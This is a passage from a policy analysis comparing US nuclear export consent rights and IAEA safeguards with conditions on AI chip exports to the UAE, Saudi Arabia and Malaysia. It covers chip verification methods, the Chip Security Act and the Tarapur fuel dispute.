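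The three cases suggest that recipient governments accept conditions most reliably when US law bars officials from selling without them. All three governments accepted the consent rights required by statute. When demands were only US policy, the UAE agreed to those it didn't mind, and the other two governments waited until the United States wanted something from them. Chip exports have no equivalent of Section 123, so nearly every condition is open to similar bargaining.

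### Microsoft's contract with G42

The closest chip counterpart to a nuclear agreement is the set of arrangements between the United States and the UAE. These began with G42, an Emirati AI company that needed US licenses to get the best American chips. G42 had used Huawei equipment and had business ties in China, which worried US officials. By early 2024, before it had the licenses, G42 had said it would phase out Chinese hardware and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

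An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement as binding and lists its subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The agreement's text is not public.

Two private companies, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, carry out the agreement. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts and could pursue G42's assets in many countries.

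Arbitration is in some ways a better remedy than those BIS has. Most governments, including the UAE's, have joined a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, whereas no treaty obliges them to enforce a BIS penalty. But Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company that it partly owns and whose board its president, Brad Smith, joined. It might well prefer to settle a breach quietly. An award of money also would not give US officials a say over who uses the chips.

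### From a framework to 35,000 chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a broader framework. Its centerpiece is a planned 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers, which G42 is building there with American partners. The UAE promised to align its security rules with US rules, prevent the diversion of US technology, and invest in American data centers. These commitments are general, and the published descriptions do not name any act for which the UAE must seek US approval.

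Reuters reported a preliminary understanding between the United States and the UAE that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the country. Neither government has published such a quota.

Approvals came slowly. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 for chips equivalent to about 60,000 of the older A100. G42 waited until November 19, when the Commerce Department authorized it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a faster version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The department approved the same number that day for Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company. The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington at the time, and the two governments also announced their framework for nuclear cooperation during the visit. The department made both chip approvals conditional on "rigorous security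 and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

Even if they were all the slower B200, 35,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 1.26 billion, well above the 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the entire UAE on ordinary licenses.

Humain has announced plans to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so the approval covers about 6 percent of that maximum. G42 had received its first chips by May 2026, about a year after the framework, when the UAE's ambassador confirmed a delivery. The delay suggests that Washington was at least willing to make a favored buyer wait.

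### Visibility, or a right to refuse

G42 runs its US chips inside what it calls a *Regulated Technology Environment*, which it describes as a secure system developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. The company lists screened staff, controls on physical and remote access, continuous logging, and separation of the regulated chips from other equipment. G42's claims have some official support. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an April State Department statement that calls the environment "already operational". The department also promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

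In 2026 G42 announced a *common operating picture*, which would show US officials where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 intends to use cryptography to track *tokens*, the short pieces of text or other data that a model processes. A record of tokens could show how heavily a customer was using the system, but not necessarily whether the customer was writing advertisements or malicious code, because that depends on the content.

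Accounts differ on how much of this system exists. G42 announced that it intended to build it. The State Department said in April that G42 and its partners were "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy calls it a pilot but also writes, in the present tense, that the system tracks every token and verifies in real time that only authorized parties use the chips. The State Department's wording is the safest guide to the system's status that spring, and nothing public shows that US officials now receive such a feed.

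Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised the plan but called it "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably stop providing the information without breaking an agreement, unless the unpublished conditions of its export approval require that information. The plan, as publicly described, also gives US officials no way to stop a job or refuse a customer.

| Arrangement | Who accepted it | What is public | Can US officials refuse a use? |
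|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement (2024) | Microsoft and G42 | Subjects, and press reports on enforcement | No published right |
| Framework (May 2025) | US and UAE governments | General commitments | No published right |
| Export approvals (November 2025) | G42 and Humain, as buyers | Quantity and the existence of conditions | Possibly, under unpublished conditions |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42 | Company's list of controls | No published right |
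| Common operating picture (2026) | G42, voluntarily | Statement of intent | No, it would provide information |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | No acceptance needed | Full text | Yes, for large customers from China and other listed countries |

On the public evidence, the UAE chip arrangements may let Washington see what happens to the chips, but its clearest right to refuse a use comes from a regulation it wrote alone. The embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard", the phrase Americans use for the UAE's nuclear agreement. But in that agreement, a public, treaty-like text, the UAE government itself gives up two named activities, whereas most of the detailed promises in the chip arrangements come from one company.

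Knowing who uses the chips is still valuable. For decades the United States had a right to refuse reprocessing but poor records of where its nuclear material was. If the common operating picture works, US officials would have the opposite problem with G42. They could see an improper user, but to stop the misuse they would have to rely on the November 2026 rule, G42's cooperation or a threat to withhold the next shipment.

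The threat of refusing shipments to the UAE may now be weaker. The UAE Embassy reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains close US partners. Under the October 2023 chip rule, countries in that group were exempt from the main license requirement for accelerators. If the exemption applies to the UAE, US officials have given up a routine opportunity to refuse shipments, much as they did with reprocessing in Japan. They could reverse the decision, but withdrawing this status from a declared partner would have diplomatic consequences.

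### Who needs whom

The UAE will need far more chips than G42's 35,000 GB300s. Each GB300 uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would need about 250,000 such chips, and the full 5 gigawatts about 2.5 million. The UAE will also have to keep replacing chips as they become outdated.

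Scarcity also makes an American refusal to sell believable. Nvidia has struggled to meet demand, so chips that do not go to Abu Dhabi can go to another buyer. Westinghouse has no comparable line of waiting customers. If Riyadh buys a reactor from Rosatom, an American supplier loses the sale and decades of fuel and service contracts. Losing a chip customer therefore hurts the United States less than losing a reactor customer, at least while the shortage lasts.

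The UAE has something to offer in return, including cheap energy, quick construction and a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. American AI companies also want the data centers. South Korea was in a similar position in 2025, when it gained influence because the United States needed its money and industry.

Huawei is the main alternative. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without closing a deal. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of a newer model in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, the Abu Dhabi campus alone could absorb several times that many chips, and Chinese companies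 want them too.

The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of American technology, "We are not hedging." A buyer with a good alternative would normally avoid declaring such loyalty, because being able to switch gives it leverage in negotiations. Al Otaiba apparently judged that the UAE would gain more by reassuring Washington than by threatening to buy elsewhere.

Malaysia has a different problem, because the November 2026 rule restricts business that its data centers want. An operator in Johor could try to serve Chinese tenants with Huawei chips, though BIS has warned that using them may also violate US rules. But the Shanghai company went to Johor for Nvidia accelerators, and it could rent Huawei's at home. The operator would therefore have trouble replacing both the chips and the tenant's business.

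## How compliance is checked

An operator that would lose its best tenant by obeying the November 2026 rule has a reason to break it secretly, and the US government can act only against leases it knows about. Suppliers of reactor fuel had the same problem with plutonium. They left most of the checking to the IAEA, whose inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants since the 1960s.

### From declaration to inspection

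A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The country declares all its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors check the building against the design and agree with the operator on where the plant will measure material going in and out.

From then on, much of the work is bookkeeping. The operator records every receipt and shipment, and the government passes the figures to the agency. About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and calculates the *material unaccounted for*:

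opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium store opens the year with 300 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150. It should end the year with 350. If the count comes to 348, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, which would be alarming in a store full of sealed cans.

In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes in solution and some sticks to the equipment, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent. Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year at full capacity, so the error on a yearly balance would be about 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms. Monthly balances would lower this to about 22 kilograms,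 still enough for two bombs.

In 2003, Japanese officials disclosed that the Tokai plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than the fuel should have contained. They later cut the gap to 59 kilograms, mainly by correcting for plutonium in the waste and for radioactive decay. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but accounting alone could not have ruled out theft.

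Inspectors use seals and cameras. A seal should show if someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Cameras in tamper-indicating housings watch storage pools and doorways. If the seals are intact and the pictures show no movement, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement. Otherwise they measure again. During visits, they compare the operator's books with the reports the government sent, count items, and choose some at random to weigh or test for radiation. They send small samples to a laboratory near Vienna.

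The agency bases its goals on two numbers. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. A *timeliness goal* is how soon inspectors aim to detect that such an amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
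| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in every 1,500 kilograms of uranium, and the holder would have to enrich it further to make a weapon. Inspectors can therefore visit a store of fresh fuel much less often than a store of plutonium.

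### Looking beyond the declared sites

Accounting covers only what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites. The Arms Control Association traces the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA finalized in 1997, to discoveries in Iraq and North Korea.

Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors go where the nuclear material is. The protocol also lets them visit places that hold none, such as centrifuge factories and research laboratories, as well as uranium mines. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and they can go to undeclared locations to resolve an inconsistency. The government must also report more, including its fuel-cycle research and relevant imports.

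Inspectors also collect environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth, and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, however. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 countries and Euratom have ratified one, but Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the pending US agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require one.

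### What the inspectors leave to the supplier

The IAEA checks whether a country has diverted material from peaceful use. It works under an agreement with that country, and the United States is not a party to it. A government that plans to reprocess has to inform the agency but does not need its permission. If a utility reprocessed American fuel without US consent, inspectors would measure the separated plutonium and add it to the accounts, since they do not record which supplier has a claim on it.

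The United States has to rely on its own records, its intelligence or the partner's honesty to discover a breach of its consent rights. IAEA inspection helps indirectly. A partner that told the United States its fuel was still in the pool, but told the IAEA it had dissolved the fuel, would run a serious risk of exposure, even though the agency keeps its figures confidential.

Suppliers also plan ahead in case the IAEA stops inspecting. Section 123 requires safeguards for as long as the supplied material remains in the country, so US agreements commonly provide for *fallback safeguards*. If the IAEA is not applying its safeguards, the two governments must arrange a substitute that gives equivalent assurance. The supplier may then be able to review plant designs, demand records and send its own inspectors. American inspectors did this work in the early years of Atoms for Peace, before the United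 States transferred it to the IAEA country by country.

India accepted a weaker version in its 2008 agreement, under which the two governments should consult and agree on appropriate verification measures if the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards. The stronger versions may also be of little help when safeguards fail. The most likely cause of failure is that the host government has expelled the inspectors, and a government that expels the IAEA is unlikely to admit Americans in its place. Fallback safeguards would be more useful if the agency failed for some other reason, such as a lack of money.

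### Counting chips in a building

A chip inspector would first need to know what a data center is supposed to contain, but no government sends anyone such a declaration. BIS has the quantities on license applications and export filings, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these add up past shipments and don't show what is in a building today. Only data centers with validated end user status have to report their inventory.

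BIS officers can already visit foreign buyers with the host government's permission. An inspector checks serial numbers against a list, much as an IAEA inspector counts fuel assemblies. Checking serial numbers may not be enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they satisfied inspectors with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, when the real servers had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. Better still, the inspector could switch on a chip and have it identify itself with the secret cryptographic key its manufacturer built in. IAEA inspectors likewise measure radiation because a container's label is weak evidence of what is inside.

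Visits take a lot of staff time, and BIS is short of staff. The same paper suggests asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Owners are used to removing faulty chips. Staff at one American computing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Nobody has tried such a scheme for export controls, and it would need a register of owners that doesn't exist.

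*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers to check on them.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

Most proposals for checking location remotely rely on the speed of light. A *landmark server* at a known place sends a challenge to the chip over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. This distance defines a circle around the server that must contain the chip. With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

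In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed round trips between rented Nvidia chips and a public network of measuring points. For a B200, the nearest point recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 kilometers away. After discarding one impossible reading, they used 168 points to place the chip within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center, and they correctly ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site.

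The results were much worse without a nearby measuring point. Another run, for a machine said to be in Sofia, had measurements from only 30 points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, and the method accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia.

Locating a chip to within even 270 kilometers would often be enough for export control. The Johor data center is about 1,900 kilometers from the nearest part of China, so a chip in China would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor. A reply in 2 milliseconds would therefore show that the chip is not in China. But the same measurement could not show whether the chip was in Johor or in Singapore, just across the strait. It would also be little use for a data center in Hanoi, roughly 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, unless there was a landmark server nearby.

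A fast reply to a landmark server shows that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, since its operator may have delayed the signal. A chip that is switched off or still in a crate gives no reply. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret and the landmark servers being trustworthy.

The cost of location verification is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide. Developers have demonstrated a basic version on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but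 no one has published a trial across a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cautiously recommends a central system of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects the system to raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. That warning seems right. Location verification can catch an unapproved reexport, but its largest shortcoming for a consent right is that it can't reveal a change of tenant, even when the technology works. In the Johor example, the chips never leave Malaysia, so they would answer every challenge promptly and from the right place while the Shanghai company trained its model.

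### Nvidia's software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data centers to monitor their own chips, could supply part of this information. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and released it free of charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and how busy each chip is to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it collects.

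The service can also test whether a chip is genuine and its built-in software unaltered. The chip signs measurements with its own key, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. The test works on Blackwell chips and their successors but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. If the Johor data center has H100s, Nvidia could see their readings but could not use this test to confirm them.

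Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that Nvidia's software can estimate a chip's location from signal delay about as precisely as ordinary internet services do. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could stop smuggling. In its announcement, Nvidia called the service optional and denied that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

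On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its *neocloud* customers outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt the previously optional software. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia is thus imposing by contract a kind of monitoring that no host government has accepted by treaty. It also has a conflict of interest, because it earns its money from the customers it would be monitoring. CSET recommends that a certified third party run any official system to avoid such conflicts.

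### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Within a year of the act's passage, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

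A July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists timed signals to a landmark server as one option, along with periodic on-site audits and certifications from American companies that control the chips, and lets the Secretary accept others. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the committee's later text still requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can arrange for the right chips to be there. The objection is sound, though the word "periodic" doesn't prevent the department from making surprise visits.

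The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. The association's statement and the one Foster reported could both be true, since a company may be able to build a feature without knowing how well it would work against smugglers.

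On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the defense act's text was due within days. Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so the bill will probably become law, though it had not by December 5.

If the final text follows the committee's version, chips already abroad would not need a mechanism until someone transferred them. BIS treats a large new Chinese tenancy as a transfer, so the act might apply to the Johor data center when it signed its Shanghai customer. The act would require proof of the chips' location, which would not be in dispute.

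### Who the customer is and how much it uses

A data center's records are the most direct evidence of a change of tenant. They show who signed the lease, how many chips the customer has and for how long. The operator can use them to work out whether the customer exceeds the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Exporters and data centers already check their customers, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the usual check as collecting a company's name, address, declared affiliations and accounts. For riskier customers, they propose tracing the real owners with commercial databases, which are only as good as the corporate records behind them. They rate customer checks as moderately effective, based on their own judgment rather than a test.

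They also propose *compute provisioning audits*, in which a cloud company reports twice a year how much computing each large customer used. It would calculate this as

number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use

A 290-day run on all 10,000 chips in Johor would total about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An auditor could check that total against bills and electricity use, so an operator would find it hard to hide such a run without falsifying several sets of records. A customer that split its work among several companies would be harder to catch unless those companies shared information. No regulator yet runs audits of this kind.

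These records show how much the customer computed but not what it computed. An auditor with the bills alone could not tell a language model from a recommender system, even though the November rule requires a Chinese customer to get approval for only one of them. The usual remedy is to check whether the declared purpose fits the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low because a front company can choose a line of business to match.

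### Proving what the chips did

Several proposals would use records from the developer or the chips to prove what work took place. In one, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used. An inspector then repeats a randomly chosen stretch of the training on trusted chips and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. In another, the chips log their activity or report prohibited uses automatically. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that inspectors would probably need chips with such logs to detect unauthorized training in a data center they visited. They add that how well some of these hardware methods work in the real world is still unknown.

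None of this is in use for export control. Nvidia's integrity test is the closest existing product, but it confirms only that the chip is genuine and unaltered, not what the chip is being used for. G42's planned token tracking has much the same limit.

Repeating a stretch of training also tests only the runs a developer has declared. To rule out secret runs, an inspector would need to account for all the chips' time, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. The 10,000 chips in Johor provide 87.6 million hours of chip time a year. If the accounts were accurate to 1 percent, as in a reprocessing plant, 876,000 hours could go unexplained, almost a third of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. At a data center with 32,000 chips, the same margin could cover an entire run of that size.

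The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chip inspectors. Someone who takes 100 grams of plutonium a month has 8 kilograms after seven years. Short periods of use on scattered chips don't add up like this, because a large training run needs many chips working closely together at the same time. An inspector could look for a few thousand chips that were busy together for weeks and ignore most of the small gaps.

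### What an inspector can observe

Plutonium can be difficult to measure, but whatever its owner does, it has weight, gives off radiation and leaves particles behind. A laboratory can identify it without the operator's help, even years after a cleanup. Computation leaves no such residue, so once the operator has deleted the files and logs, the chips look the same whether they trained a model or ran a shopping site. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* makes a similar criticism of tracking, arguing that a chip's location is meaningful only in context.

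Those who think large training runs can be checked reply that the runs themselves produce physical signs while under way. Belfield emphasizes that they need huge, expensive, visible buildings and that only a few companies can afford them. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the amount of computing from a site's electricity use, but concede that this may reveal only large violations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish monitoring known data centers from finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring known sites to remain manageable, since inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated training runs. If doubts remained, someone could cut the power to the whole building. Their argument covers what would be technically possible with inspectors permanently on site. It does not address whether any host government would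 agree to this, and most of the tools are still proposals.

Finding hidden sites gets harder as dangerous models need less computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The Johor data center is about that size. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but located the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. On this evidence, inspectors could probably verify a very large training run in a data center they were allowed to enter, but could not rely on noticing the smaller runs that the November rule also covers, such as one on 759 H100s.

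### What tenants and host states would have to reveal

An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without learning much about the operator's business, but checking a training run can require access to the model's weights and training data, which are often the most valuable things a tenant owns. Even from a log of chip use, a rival could learn when a drug company had begun a major project. A tenant may also have promised its own customers, such as hospitals, that nobody else will see their data.

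Host governments have a separate objection, which is that inspectors would be examining their companies and perhaps their ministries on behalf of a foreign power. Wasil and colleagues accept that intrusive checks could raise privacy and sovereignty concerns. China has already complained about the chips themselves. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

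Supporters have a good answer to concerns about location tracking. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a future chip could measure its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill expressly does not require a kill switch, and that companies would hold the location data instead of the government.

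Checks on how chips are used give only partial answers. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. That protects the customer, but the auditor would still need other evidence to tell which customer was using the chip and why. A check that reveals less about a computation is also less useful for deciding whether it needed consent. Nuclear inspectors have an easier trade-off, because the Additional Protocol lets a host cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and inspectors can usually still find out whether uranium is present.

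### Who would send the inspectors

No independent body now inspects data centers on behalf of an origin state. Checks rely on BIS's own officers, Nvidia's software, and operators' reports on themselves. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, whom exporters could hire to visit data centers and review their customer checks, but no such system exists. Accredited auditors would help BIS, a small agency, oversee more exports, though exporters may hope for lenient auditors because they would be paying them.

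Belfield's International AI Agency would be closer to the IAEA. Governments would first agree on safeguards for the most advanced AI systems, and the agency would then monitor whether members followed them. Trial inspections of data centers come in the last of his five phases. Inspectors could use a register of uniquely identified chips to compare what they found with what a country was supposed to have. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

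An agency on that model would also inherit the IAEA's division of labor. It could tell its members whether a data center in Malaysia had carried out a forbidden training run, but it would have no reason to check whether a Shanghai tenant had US permission to use the data center. BIS-accredited auditors could check that because they would be applying US rules, though Malaysia might hesitate to admit them for the same reason. A treaty between the United States and Malaysia could assign both checks to one inspector. The Saudi safeguards agreement is a partial precedent, since it would send IAEA inspectors to sites of US-Saudi cooperation under terms the United States negotiated.

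## What an origin state can do about a breach

Suppose US officials learned that the Johor data center was renting 10,000 accelerators to its Shanghai customer without a license. They could fine the operator, pressure the Malaysian government and hold back the next shipment of chips, but none of this would switch off the accelerators. The United States has had the same difficulty with nuclear exports since the 1970s, most seriously in India and Taiwan.

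### The right of return

The most drastic nuclear remedy is to demand everything back. Before the 2008 agreement with India, the State Department told Congress that the United States would do this by giving written notice to end the agreement and stopping cooperation, and that it could do both at once, according to Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008), in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions*. In Burns (2007), *Briefing on Status of US-India Civil Nuclear Deal*, the chief US negotiator says he preserved the right for "the worst case hypothetical event". The agreement also states that using the right "would have profound implications" for relations between the two countries. No other 123 agreement contains that phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*.

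The United States appears never to have formally invoked its right to demand nuclear material back. Many countries have returned American material, mostly highly enriched fuel from research reactors, but under programs they joined voluntarily. India's first nuclear test came four years before Congress made the right a standard condition, and its next tests, in 1998, came after its agreement with the United States had expired.

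Recovering exports is also difficult in practice. Milhollin (1987) points out in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* that nobody can dismantle a power reactor and ship it home. He thought that retrieving even the spent fuel from India's Tarapur power station would take many years, because shipping casks were scarce and the railroad to Bombay had limited capacity. The United States would also have to know where its material was, and its records of material abroad were poor. Finally, it would have to be willing to take the material back, and spent fuel is highly radioactive.

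### The fuel for Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station has two reactors that General Electric built in the 1960s with the help of an $80 million American loan. The agreement of August 1963, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), committed the United States to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed. India promised to fuel the station only with that uranium and material produced from it. India could reprocess the spent fuel in its own plants only after both governments made a "joint determination" that safeguards would work there. If India broke the safeguards terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand its equipment and material back.

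India also wrote a reservation into the text, stating that it accepted safeguards on the American equipment because the station would use only American fuel. The United States disagreed, but the reservation gave India grounds to argue that inspections would end if the fuel supply stopped.

The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from the CIRUS reactor, which used American heavy water that India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. The State Department avoided a confrontation. According to Milhollin, it reported that India had mixed American and Indian heavy water, so nobody could establish the plutonium's origin conclusively. It also admitted that CIRUS had started up with only American heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, while the United States kept selling fuel for the Tarapur reactors.

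The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made it much harder for the United States to supply India with nuclear fuel, because it required India to accept inspection of all its nuclear plants, and India refused. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two shipments totaling about 38 tons. President Carter overrode the commission, the House voted to block him, and the Senate allowed the shipments by two votes. India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that only one of the shipments had arrived by October 1982 (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). He argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. His argument was strong because the United States holds its own partners to the rule that domestic law is no excuse for breaking an agreement.

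A US refusal to supply fuel would therefore have endangered the rights it was meant to protect. India warned that a cut-off would breach the agreement and release India from safeguards and its peaceful-use promise. Milhollin thought India was probably bluffing, since any other supplier would have imposed stricter terms. The Reagan administration did not test the threat. In July 1982 it proposed that France supply the fuel under the 1963 terms, and the first French shipment arrived in May 1983.

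The French contract left the two main disputes open. The foreign minister told parliament that France had no objection to reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected. A US spokesman insisted that India still needed Washington's consent to reprocess. The Indian editorial *Making A Mess* (Girilal Jain Archive) blamed the government for not settling this before it let the Americans hand over their duty to supply.

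### Did US rights end in 1993?

India claimed that it could already reprocess the spent fuel. It argued that the joint determination was no longer necessary because the IAEA had taken over inspection at Tarapur in 1971 and had agreed in 1980 to apply safeguards at India's reprocessing plant there. Milhollin answers that the agency could not warn other governments within the one to three weeks India would need to turn separated plutonium into a bomb. He adds that measurement errors at the plant reportedly ran as high as 10 percent. But his warning test comes from the 1978 act, not the 1963 agreement, so it is open to India's objection about retroactive law. A simpler answer is that the agreement required both governments to make the determination, and the United States had not made it.

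The larger dispute was over a clause stating that the agreement "shall remain in force for a period of thirty (30) years". India read this to mean that every US right would end in October 1993. Milhollin estimated that by then the spent fuel would contain about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 225 bombs.

He argues that neither government could have intended this, because India could then have acquired a stock of bomb material simply by buying fuel for 30 years and waiting. Uranium delivered in 1987 would have left the reactor in 1992 and cooled until 1993, when all restrictions on it would have ended. On his reading, the 30 years limited only the promise to supply fuel and matched the expected life of the reactors.

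This is persuasive for the promise of peaceful use but less so for the consent right, because two governments could sensibly agree to permanent inspection and a permanent ban on weapons while letting a duty to ask permission lapse. The text does not settle the matter. Most US agreements of the time had the same wording, so the outcome mattered well beyond India. Section 123 has since removed the doubt about safeguards by requiring them to continue after the agreement ends.

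The delay weakened the US position. In 1984 the Wisconsin Project's legal brief *Tarapur* urged the United States to have France suspend fuel deliveries at once unless India promised to respect US rights after 1993. Once the last fuel had arrived, there would be no deliveries left to suspend. Successive administrations let the deliveries continue.

*Fuel for Controversy* (Kanavi 1993) reported that talks were still deadlocked when the agreement expired on October 24, 1993. France also stopped supplying fuel, because it now required inspection of all India's nuclear plants. India planned to reprocess the spent fuel and put the plutonium back into the Tarapur reactors. *France stops supply of uranium* (India Environment Portal) quotes a US embassy official's warning that Washington would react "very sharply" if it did.

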